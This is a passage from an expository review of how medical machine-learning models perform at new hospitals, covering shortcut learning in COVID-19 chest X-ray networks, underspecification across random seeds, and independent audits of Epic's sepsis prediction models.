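In 2020, many of the new networks for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays were trained on data with an extreme version of the same fault. All their positive images came from one source and all their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a network using 408 positive images from websites and figures in scientific papers, and negative images from NIH. The network lost half of its predictive performance when they tested it on images from the Valencia region of Spain.

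Another experiment reversed the direction, training networks on positive and negative images that both came from Valencia. This data set should have been fairer, but the negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, in different years. The networks again did well on internal test data and poorly on the other data.

DeGrave and colleagues checked two other explanations. The first was that large networks might be unusually prone to shortcuts, but the gap was no smaller with a smaller network or a logistic regression. The second was that the task might have changed. Images chosen for publication probably show obvious disease, whereas the positive label in Valencia came from a laboratory test, and some of those patients' X-rays might look normal. The gap persisted when the team relabelled the Valencia images so that only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of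 COVID-19 counted as positive.

Next they swapped the left/right markers between one COVID-19-positive and one COVID-19-negative X-ray. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these raised the negative image's log-odds more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's log-odds more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top edge of the image, where they tended to be in positive images, also raised the predicted odds. These tests on individual images show that the network used the markers and the patient's position, but they don't measure how much its overall performance depended on them.

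A shortcut may also work at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to predict the patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or from back to front, and these networks stayed accurate on the other data set. If men are overrepresented among the COVID-19 patients at both hospitals, a network that recognises male anatomy will do better than chance at both without using any information from the lungs. The COVID-19 classifier lost half of its performance at the new hospital, and some of the rest could come from such shortcuts, so DeGrave and colleagues concluded that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for less than half of the original performance. Their claim about the remaining half is less secure, because they showed that shortcuts were available but did not measure how much the classifier relied on them.

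Zech and colleagues described a similar case. Many of the NIH images labelled as a collapsed lung show the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. A network that detects the tube may score well at every hospital, because every hospital uses chest tubes, yet miss the untreated emergency department patients it is supposed to find.

In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) used each patient's clinical context to estimate how likely each finding was before the X-ray. When they matched or reweighted patients so that this prior probability no longer correlated with the label, the models performed worse, much as the hip-fracture network did after matching.

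DeGrave and colleagues also warned about unsupervised domain adaptation, which uses a new hospital's unlabelled images during training. One popular approach trains the network to remove information about which source an image came from. This cannot work if all the positives come from one source and all the negatives from another, because removing information about the source also removes information about the label.

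### Equal test scores and different behaviour

In these examples, using the shortcut raised the model's score on the internal test. Models with similar scores on a random test set can also behave differently later. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with about the same score on held-out data. Which model a developer gets may depend on an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed that sets the network's starting weights.

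Researchers trained a network to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained it ten times, changing only the random seed in the last stage of training, and compared the ten versions on a standard test set and on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The AUROCs varied more between versions on the new camera than on the standard test. Some extra variation was expected because the new-camera test had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test, but the difference was larger than the sample sizes would explain (P = 0.007). Two versions with nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras had clearly different calibration on the new one.

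D'Amour and colleagues ran a similar experiment on photographs of skin conditions, with a less certain result. Accuracy on individual skin types varied more between versions of the model than overall accuracy did, but sampling noise could explain this for three of the four skin types they tested. The fourth had P = 0.03, which is weak evidence given four comparisons, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

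Their third medical example used the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict acute kidney injury within 48 hours. Fifteen versions, from five seeds and three types of network, had almost the same score on ordinary test data (between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that combines sensitivity and PPV). The researchers then shifted the time of day of every entry in the test records and deleted blood tests that are not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. Scores fell and spread further apart, and two versions that differed only in their seed changed their decisions for mostly different patients. Some versions had come to depend more than others on when staff order tests, which can change with a rota. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time of day did just as well on ordinary test data, so the dependence was unnecessary.

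Certificates based on Hoeffding's bound can therefore be valid and almost equal for all 15 versions, yet give little indication of which versions will still perform well after a change in routine. A test at a new hospital also applies only to the network tested, so developers need to test again if they retrain it, even with the same training procedure and data.

In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained seven neural network designs on each of four public chest X-ray collections and tested them on all four. Two of the designs, when trained on images from a Boston hospital, had AUROCs of 0.872 and 0.875 there. On images from a Spanish hospital, one had an AUROC of 0.860 and the other 0.485, slightly worse than chance.

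### Newer networks and commercial products

The networks in the 2018 and 2020 experiments are old for this field. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a very large and varied set of images, and adapt it to a medical task. The measured loss in performance varies across recent cross-hospital tests.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH images and tested them on 720 X-rays from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, also from 2026, describes networks trained on the Boston images and tested on NIH and Stanford images. Some of these networks started from DINOv3, a foundation model trained on images without labels. The table lists some results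 from both papers alongside those of Rafferty and Rajan. The AUROCs are averages over several findings, which differ between studies.

| Source | Trained at | Tested at | Internal AUROC | External AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapagai and colleagues | NIH | Stanford | 0.857 | 0.824 |
| Chapagai and colleagues | NIH | Hanoi | 0.829 | 0.893 |
| *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer* | Boston | NIH | 0.793 | 0.783 |
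| Rafferty and Rajan | NIH | Stanford | 0.921 | 0.516 |
| Rafferty and Rajan | Boston | Stanford | 0.879 | 0.501 |

The higher score in Hanoi probably comes from the labels. Five radiologists agreed on the labels there, whereas errors in the automatic NIH labels probably lower the internal score. Because of this effect, which Zech and colleagues had anticipated, a higher external score need not reflect better performance at the new hospital.

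The results for Stanford are harder to reconcile. Networks trained at NIH lost 3 points there in one study and 40 in another. Networks trained in Boston lost 2.3 to 2.7 points at Stanford according to *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer*, compared with 38 in the table. Both results in each pair come from the same hospitals, so most of the disagreement must come from how the researchers prepared the images, chose the labels or trained the networks.

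Poor labels at Stanford cannot fully explain the score at chance, because Rafferty and Rajan's networks scored up to 0.848 there when trained on Stanford's images. Rafferty and Rajan kept only X-rays taken from back to front, discarded many images to make the findings more balanced, and trained each design once. None of these choices obviously explains a score at chance. The networks may have relied on an unusually strong shortcut, since Rafferty and Rajan found that a classifier could identify which collection an image came from almost perfectly. Image processing may also have differed between the collections.

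*An Adaptive Deep Learning Framework for Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) also reports a large drop in AUROC, from above 0.84 internally to between 0.63 and 0.65 at Stanford. Its networks scored only 0.44 to 0.48 for fluid around the lungs, which other networks detect fairly easily. A score below 0.5 means the ranking is partly reversed, which again suggests a mismatch in labels or processing.

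If the best recent tests are representative, classifiers now lose about 1 to 4 points in ranking performance between large American hospitals, compared with 5.5 and 8.5 points for the single-hospital networks of 2018. Foundation models may explain little of that improvement. Between Boston and NIH, a network that started from ordinary photographs lost 0.9 points, and one that started from the foundation model DINOv3 lost 1.0. The recent tests also cover several findings, most of which are less ambiguous than pneumonia.

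Foundation models are harder to validate externally because their training data may already include images from the "external" hospital. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), an audit of tuberculosis screening, does not count one model's result on the Hanoi images as independent evidence because its developers had trained it on that collection. For other models in the audit, public documentation does not make clear whether the training data included the test images. An ordinary network in the same audit was nearly perfect on held-out images from its source but much worse on two outside groups of patients. The output of foundation models can also reveal which hospital an image came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tests whether a simple classifier can use the output of models for microscope slides to identify the centre that supplied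 the tissue, and concludes that current models are not robust to differences between centres.

Alert thresholds have not improved in the same way. Chapagai and colleagues chose a threshold for each finding at NIH and kept it at the other hospitals. At Stanford, one network's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, or about one of 121 patients, and its sensitivity for an enlarged heart fell from 40.9% to 13.6%. Its AUROC for both findings was still above 0.82. Some other sensitivities rose. Rafferty and Rajan mostly saw the opposite failure, in which thresholds flagged nearly everyone at the new hospital. A hospital that adopted one of these networks would not know in advance whether it would flag too few patients or too many.

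Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether saliency maps, which highlight the influential parts of an image, can help identify wrong predictions. DeGrave and colleagues had argued that developers should use explanation methods such as these before any clinical use. Many products would show a map next to each prediction so that the reader can notice when the highlighted region makes no sense. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and tested whether this helped to detect errors beyond using the network's own confidence. It improved the AUROC for detecting errors by at most 0.011. For one network, greater concentration on the chest was associated with slightly more errors at NIH and fewer in Hanoi, so a rule fitted at NIH made error detection worse in Hanoi. These results do not undermine the use of saliency maps to look for shortcuts across a whole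 data set, which is how DeGrave and colleagues had used them.

Researchers have also tested products with regulatory approval at new hospitals, though few of these tests allow a comparison with internal results. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) ran hChestXR, which has the CE mark required for sale in the European Union, on 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. At the manufacturer's threshold, its sensitivity ranged from 64% for partly collapsed lung tissue to 91% for fractures, and its specificity ranged from 82% to 98%. All the patients had also had a CT scan, so they were probably sicker than typical X-ray patients. The researchers counted only abnormalities that were visible on the X-ray. The software gave only yes-or-no answers, not probabilities, so they could not calculate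 an AUROC or check calibration.

Two products for other kinds of scan had favourable results. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* reports that a product for detecting blood clots on CT scans had high sensitivity and specificity in 5,042 patients at a London hospital trust. It found 11 clots that were missing from the original reports. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review, reports that the AUROC of a CE-marked product for prostate MRI fell from 0.95 internally to 0.91 externally, with almost no change in sensitivity or specificity.

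## Independent audits of the Epic sepsis model and other sepsis alerts

Many American hospitals run prediction models that came with their electronic health record (EHR) system. Epic Systems, which makes one of the most common EHRs, supplies models for sepsis, readmission and other outcomes that it trains on data from a small number of hospitals. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, call its sepsis model perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before independent researchers tested it thoroughly.

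### Sepsis and the Epic score

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in an American hospital has it. Dutta and colleagues cite evidence that each hour's delay in treatment goes with a 4% increase in mortality, so an early warning could be valuable. Doctors often cannot tell whether a patient has sepsis while it is developing, and researchers who want to count cases afterwards have to reconstruct them from the record. They have three common ways of doing so:

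- Sepsis-3, the usual research definition, requires a suspected infection, meaning that staff ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and gave antibiotics, together with a rise of at least two points on a score of organ failure called SOFA.
- SEP-1, the basis for hospital quality reporting in the United States, looks for at least two signs of widespread inflammation together with a failing organ.
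- The Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed for surveillance, requires a culture, antibiotics and a failing organ.

Two of the three depend on what staff ordered as well as on the patient's condition. This complicates every audit below.

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model, a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting, in 2018. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the development data covered more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. The software recalculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, using the patient's demographics, test results, drugs and other entries in the record. Epic suggested that hospitals set the alert threshold between 5 and 8, and reported an AUROC between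 0.76 and 0.83.

### The Michigan audit

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 1 of Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. They defined sepsis by the CDC's criteria or by a diagnosis code combined with signs of inflammation and organ failure, and it occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations (7%). The AUROC was 0.63 (95% CI 0.62 to 0.64), well below Epic's range, and calibration was also poor.

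At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18% of the total). Of these, 843 involved sepsis, a PPV of 12%. The other 1,709 cases of sepsis never triggered an alert, so sensitivity was 33%. Flagging 18% of hospitalisations at random would have caught about 18% of the sepsis cases, with a PPV of about 7%. The alerts therefore did better than chance, but staff had to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one who had sepsis at some point in the stay. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) reports a worse figure from the same audit. If staff re-evaluated patients every time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have to evaluate 109 to find one.

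The audit also compared the alerts with what clinicians were already doing. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, so about one alert in 38 was for such a patient.

### Nine more hospitals, and Epic's other models

The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 1 at nine hospitals in one network, on more than 800,000 encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so all nine hospitals fell below the range Epic reported.

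Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that Lyons and colleagues found the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. A plausible reason is that very sick patients without sepsis have many of the same abnormal results as patients with it, so the model has more trouble telling them apart. The two hospitals with the lowest AUROCs, 0.54 and 0.56, were the two where about 12% of patients had sepsis. Among the other seven, the link between prevalence and AUROC is weak. For example, a hospital with a sepsis rate of 8.2% had an AUROC of 0.70, and one with a rate of 6.5% had 0.60.

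Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, collected 22 independent tests of Epic's models and pooled the AUROCs for each model.

| Epic model | Studies | Pooled AUROC in independent tests (95% interval) | AUROC reported by Epic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, version 1 | 3 | 0.65 (0.61–0.70) | 0.76–0.83 |
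| End-of-life care | 3 | 0.76 (0.67–0.83) | 0.89 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 (0.68–0.73) | 0.73 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 (0.54–0.68) | 0.77 |
| Deterioration | 7 | 0.79 (about 0.77–0.80) | 0.80 |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the sepsis, end-of-life and readmission models performed below the ranges Epic reported. They could not make this comparison for the missed-appointments model because Epic gave no range for it, but its shortfall is also large. The deterioration index, which predicts an unplanned move to intensive care or death, performed about as well as Epic had reported.

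The table makes the readmission model look worse than it is for ordinary inpatients, because the pooled result includes 467 patients receiving intravenous antibiotics outside hospital, for whom the AUROC was 0.51, and a small group of cancer patients. Three Duke University hospitals tested the model on ordinary inpatients and found AUROCs of 0.72, 0.72 and 0.76, close to Epic's 0.73.

The pooled sepsis figure of 0.65 also describes how version 1 performed in only two health systems, despite including 922,754 patients. Nine of its eleven results come from the network that Lyons and colleagues studied. The other two come from Michigan and cover overlapping periods, so some of the same hospitalisations probably count twice. The spread between hospitals is more informative than the average.

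### Why Epic's figure was higher

The simplest explanation for the gap is that the patients differed from those in Epic's development data. The 18-point range between hospitals in one network shows that patient mix can matter a great deal. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, favour this explanation for their poor results in Houston, where 59% of patients were Hispanic and 26% were Black. However, they did not test it, and their data show no clear difference in sepsis rates between racial groups.

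Another explanation is how Epic labelled sepsis in its training data. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers on the 2021 audit, said that Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and had set the time of onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Billing practice varies between hospitals and departments, and a model trained this way learns to predict the cases that clinicians recognised. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, because the two teams had defined sepsis and its onset differently. Ostermayer and colleagues instead describe the label as a classification based on lactic acid values. This discrepancy between auditors illustrates how hard it is to judge a proprietary model from outside.

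The timing of the scores probably matters more than either. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined how much of version 1's apparent performance came from scores calculated after clinicians already suspected sepsis. They used 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They took each hospitalisation's highest score before a cut-off and repeated the analysis with three different cut-offs.

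| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before any sign of treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (lactate builds up in the blood when organs lack oxygen). In 85% of hospitalisations with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. If the analysis stops at the first such order, the model ranks patients no better than chance, and a flagged patient is about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient.

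A sepsis model can reach a high AUROC by using doctors' orders as inputs. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the score rises because the model has learned that antibiotics go with sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage, since information about the outcome has leaked into the inputs. The model may rank patients accurately, but the doctor already suspects sepsis when the alert fires.

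Using antibiotics as an input is probably not the whole explanation. The AUROC was 0.55 when Kamran and colleagues stopped at the first order for antibiotics or fluids, and 0.49 when they stopped at the first order for a blood culture or lactate test. Those tests often come first, so part of the difference may reflect an earlier cut-off. An early cut-off also gives the model less data, because the record contains significantly fewer orders at the first sign of treatment than when the patient meets the criteria. Some of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 may therefore come from sparse data rather than the model's dependence on the doctor's suspicion.

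Ostermayer and colleagues examined 145,885 emergency visits in Houston in 2023, using an alert threshold of 6. PPV was 7.6% when counting only sepsis that followed within six hours of the alert, and 31.4% when counting sepsis at any time in the visit, before or after the alert. Among patients with both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

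Epic's reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 fall between the 0.62 and 0.87 that Kamran and colleagues obtained from the same model at one hospital by changing only the time cut-off for predictions. That difference of 0.25 is larger than the 0.18 between the best and worst hospitals in the nine-hospital audit. No one has published a test of the model on the Michigan patients using Epic's original label and timing, which would show how much of the gap between Epic's figures and the Michigan result comes from the change of hospital. The available evidence suggests that a good part of the gap would remain even if the patients had been the same.

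### Epic's replies

Epic disputed the 2021 audit, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Its main objections were that the auditors had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Epic said a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms for doctors and nurses. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed, and that its customers have "complete transparency" into the model.

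The objection about the threshold does not affect the main finding, because the AUROC does not depend on any threshold. Raising the threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it could not have raised the sensitivity above 33%. Flagging the 183 patients is a real benefit if staff act on the alerts, but they were only one in 38 of the patients flagged, as calculated above. The point about tuning is stronger, because a hospital that adjusts a model to its own patients might well do better than Michigan did with the version it received. Epic later built its second version around that idea.

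*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes a spokesperson who responded to the 2024 study by saying that other organisations had published evidence that the model reduced the odds of death from sepsis by 44% and brought antibiotics forward by about 40 minutes without increasing their use. These results could be right even if the model ranks patients poorly before treatment, because a hospital that introduces alerts usually also decides who must respond to them and how quickly. The results reflect the whole programme of care, whereas Kamran and colleagues tested whether the score contains early information about sepsis.

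### Alerts at the start of the pandemic

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first patient with COVID-19, Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts because nurses reported getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from version 1 of the Epic sepsis model at 24 hospitals in four health systems around the time of their first COVID-19 cases. It used a threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

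Three weeks before the first case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients on an average day and the model flagged 953 of them, or 9%. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and the model flagged 1,363, or 21%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and the model would be expected to flag a higher share of them. The cancellations cannot account for all of the change, because if they had removed only patients whom the model did not flag, the share would have risen to about 14% and the number of flagged patients would have stayed the same instead of rising by 43%.

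Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been correct in the narrow sense that the patients had failing organs and an infection. They note that hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis, which antibiotics treat, and that these responses might not suit patients with COVID-19. Although the formula had not changed, within a few weeks a hospital's alert rate from the previous winter no longer predicted how many alerts its nurses would receive.

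### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It replaces the logistic regression with a gradient-boosted ensemble, a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Epic trained it using the Sepsis-3 definition and lets each hospital retrain it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

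Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems immediately after each switched to version 2. Two, Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University, are single referral centres. Emory Healthcare in Atlanta contributed six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth in Cleveland is a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. Because the systems had not agreed on a common alert threshold, the researchers found the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

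| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

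Epic had measured AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites of its own. Michigan's result is just below that range, Oregon's is within it, and the other two are above it. Version 2 did better at every site than version 1, which kept running in the background on the same patients and had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84. Comparing version 2's 0.82 at Michigan with version 1's earlier 0.63 would exaggerate the improvement, because the 2021 audit covered hospitalisations, whereas the newer data include emergency visits that ended with the patient going home.

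All four health systems had tuned the model on their own historical patients before using it, so the result is closer to temporal validation, with new patients at the same hospitals, than to external validation. Wong, Currey and colleagues say they cannot judge how the untuned model would have performed.

Even after tuning, the same score meant different things at different hospitals. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases at Michigan, while the threshold that caught 60% at Emory was 37. Using Emory's threshold at Michigan would miss more than 40% of cases, and using Michigan's at Emory would catch more cases but raise more false alarms. In Dutta and colleagues' hospitals, a score of 9 gave the best balance between sensitivity and specificity. They point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Each hospital has to set its threshold from its own outcomes, even after retraining the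 model.

The model's AUROC was highest where most sepsis cases began in the emergency department. Patients who arrive with an infection are easier to identify than patients who develop sepsis after days of treatment for something else, when a fever or a falling blood pressure has many possible causes.

The exclusions in the last row of the table affect the sensitivity. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count is available, because early scores vary too much, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a blood count. This removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. A threshold with 60% sensitivity among the remaining patients would catch about 42% of all cases at Michigan and about 54% at Emory.

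Version 2 appears to depend less on what doctors have already noticed. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Staff would still have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate.

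The alerts were live during the study, so they may have led staff to order cultures and antibiotics that helped patients qualify as sepsis cases. This could inflate the measured accuracy. The effect was probably small, because the sepsis rate did not rise after the switch and the hospitals had already been using version 1's alerts.

### Three definitions of sepsis, one set of scores

Dutta and colleagues measured how much the choice of definition matters while keeping the model and patients fixed. They trained version 2 on about 250,000 encounters from 2023 at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system with two large academic centres. They ran it on 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024 without showing clinicians the scores, so the model could not influence care.

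| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The precision-recall curve plots PPV against sensitivity across all thresholds, so the area under it depends on how common the outcome is. The model had its highest AUROC on SEP-1 but its largest area under the precision-recall curve on Sepsis-3, the definition it was trained on. Two teams could test the same scores on the same patients and correctly report AUROCs nine points apart if they defined sepsis differently. A nine-point difference between two published audits is therefore weak evidence that the model works better at one hospital than at the other, unless both audits used the same definition.

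Case mix has an even larger effect within this study. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and almost none of those patients had sepsis. They are easy to rank below the sepsis cases, which raises the overall AUROC. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. For predictions of sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The overall figure would mislead a hospital that wants alerts for inpatients.

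Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran and colleagues' test. For Sepsis-3, excluding scores recorded after the first blood culture or antibiotic order did not lower the AUROC, but excluding those recorded after the first lactate order reduced it to 0.75. Version 2 thus seems to depend much less on treatment than version 1 did, although it may still depend somewhat on the doctor's suspicion. Weekly measurements showed no drift but covered less than six months.

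The label itself is a deeper problem, because Sepsis-3 counts a patient as a case only if staff ordered a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis everyone missed counts as healthy, and an alert for that patient counts as a false alarm, although it would have been the most useful kind of alert. Sepsis-3 may also date onset too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* surveyed 153 clinicians at three medical centres, who read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. In the four-system test, version 2's median warning before onset was 1.9 hours at Emory and 4.2 hours at MetroHealth, the two sites with the best AUROCs. Judging from the survey, many of those alerts would come after a careful clinician had already decided to treat, though clinicians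 caring for many patients at once may be slower than those reading a written case.

### Scoring patients or scoring predictions

The AUROC for a sepsis model usually counts each patient once, although the software produces a new score every 15 minutes. Patients at Michigan received a median of 93 version 2 scores before onset or discharge. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), compared counting by patient with counting by score on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. The study used Epic's version 2 without local tuning, and clinicians did not see the scores.

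The patient-level analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for each patient with sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for every other patient. The AUROC was 0.86, a good result for external validation of the untuned model and close to what the four tuned systems achieved. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends as a starting point, sensitivity was 62% and PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one.

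The prediction-level analysis took the highest score from the previous two hours at each hour of the stay and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. Averaged over the hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Also silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, lowered the AUROC to 0.53. An early false alarm can silence the alerts that would have come just before the sepsis.

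Tuttle and colleagues give several reasons why the patient-level figure is too favourable. Its eight-hour window requires knowing in advance when sepsis will start. The figure also leaves out any false alarms that patients with sepsis had before that window. Patients without sepsis had much shorter stays, with a median of 4.7 hours against 6.8 days, so they had less time to trigger a false alarm.

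The hour-by-hour method is probably harsh in one respect, because it removes the advantage a score gets from being higher soon after arrival. Of the sepsis cases, 72% began within 12 hours of arrival, and 13.6% of predictions reached the threshold in the first two hours, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. A score based only on time since arrival would do better than chance if all predictions were pooled, but it would have an AUROC of 0.5 among patients at the same hour of their stay. In a similar way, a network reading X-rays gained 13 points in a pooled test by recognising the hospital.

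This may explain part of the disagreement with other studies. Wong, Currey and colleagues also scored individual predictions and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 within eight hours. Both studies probably pooled predictions from all hours, in which case the timing of arrival contributed to their AUROCs. Both had also retrained the model locally, while Tuttle and colleagues had not.

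The appropriate way of counting depends on how the score is used. A hospital that uses it to put patients on a watch list once per stay can reasonably use the patient-level figure. For a nurse who receives each alert as it comes, the share of alerts that are correct will be closer to the prediction-level PPV. Tuttle and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on choices such as the length of the window, and they recommend reporting both figures.

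The distinction also affects any statistical certificate for such a model. Repeated scores from one patient are not independent results. Before computing a bound, an evaluator would have to decide whether it covers patients or predictions, which definition of sepsis to use as ground truth, and whether to include scores produced after the first treatment order.

### Sepsis Watch outside Duke

Researchers at Duke University developed Sepsis Watch, another machine learning model that combines fixed patient characteristics with measurements that change during the visit. A 2025 study tested it on about 205,000 adult encounters at four emergency departments run by Summa Health, a non-profit system in northeast Ohio. Two of the departments belong to hospitals and two stand alone, so the patients and setting differed from those of a university hospital.

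Wong, Currey and colleagues cite this test when they say that version 2's AUROC was generally lower than those reported for Sepsis Watch and two other recent models. The result shows that a sepsis model can perform well in a new health system. It is not directly comparable with version 2's results, however, because the Summa test used only the first 36 hours of each encounter and only patients who came through an emergency department, where sepsis is easiest to detect. In a separate test cited by Tuttle and colleagues, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.90 on 35,076 emergency department encounters. The Summa test also could not measure how well Sepsis Watch detects cases that begin after several days in hospital, which version 2's results suggest are harder to detect.

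## External tests of COVID-19 prediction models

Audits of sepsis alerts are hard to compare because each team chose its own definition of sepsis, patients and time window. COVID-19 models were easier to compare. From early 2020, researchers built hundreds of models for this one new disease. Most hospitals confirmed it with the same type of laboratory test, and many of the models predicted death, which leaves little room for disagreement, so researchers could run many models on the same patients. Conditions also changed fast, as the surge in sepsis alerts in spring 2020 had shown, and within two years hospitals were treating vaccinated patients with new drugs for new variants of the virus.

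### Small samples and unrepresentative patients

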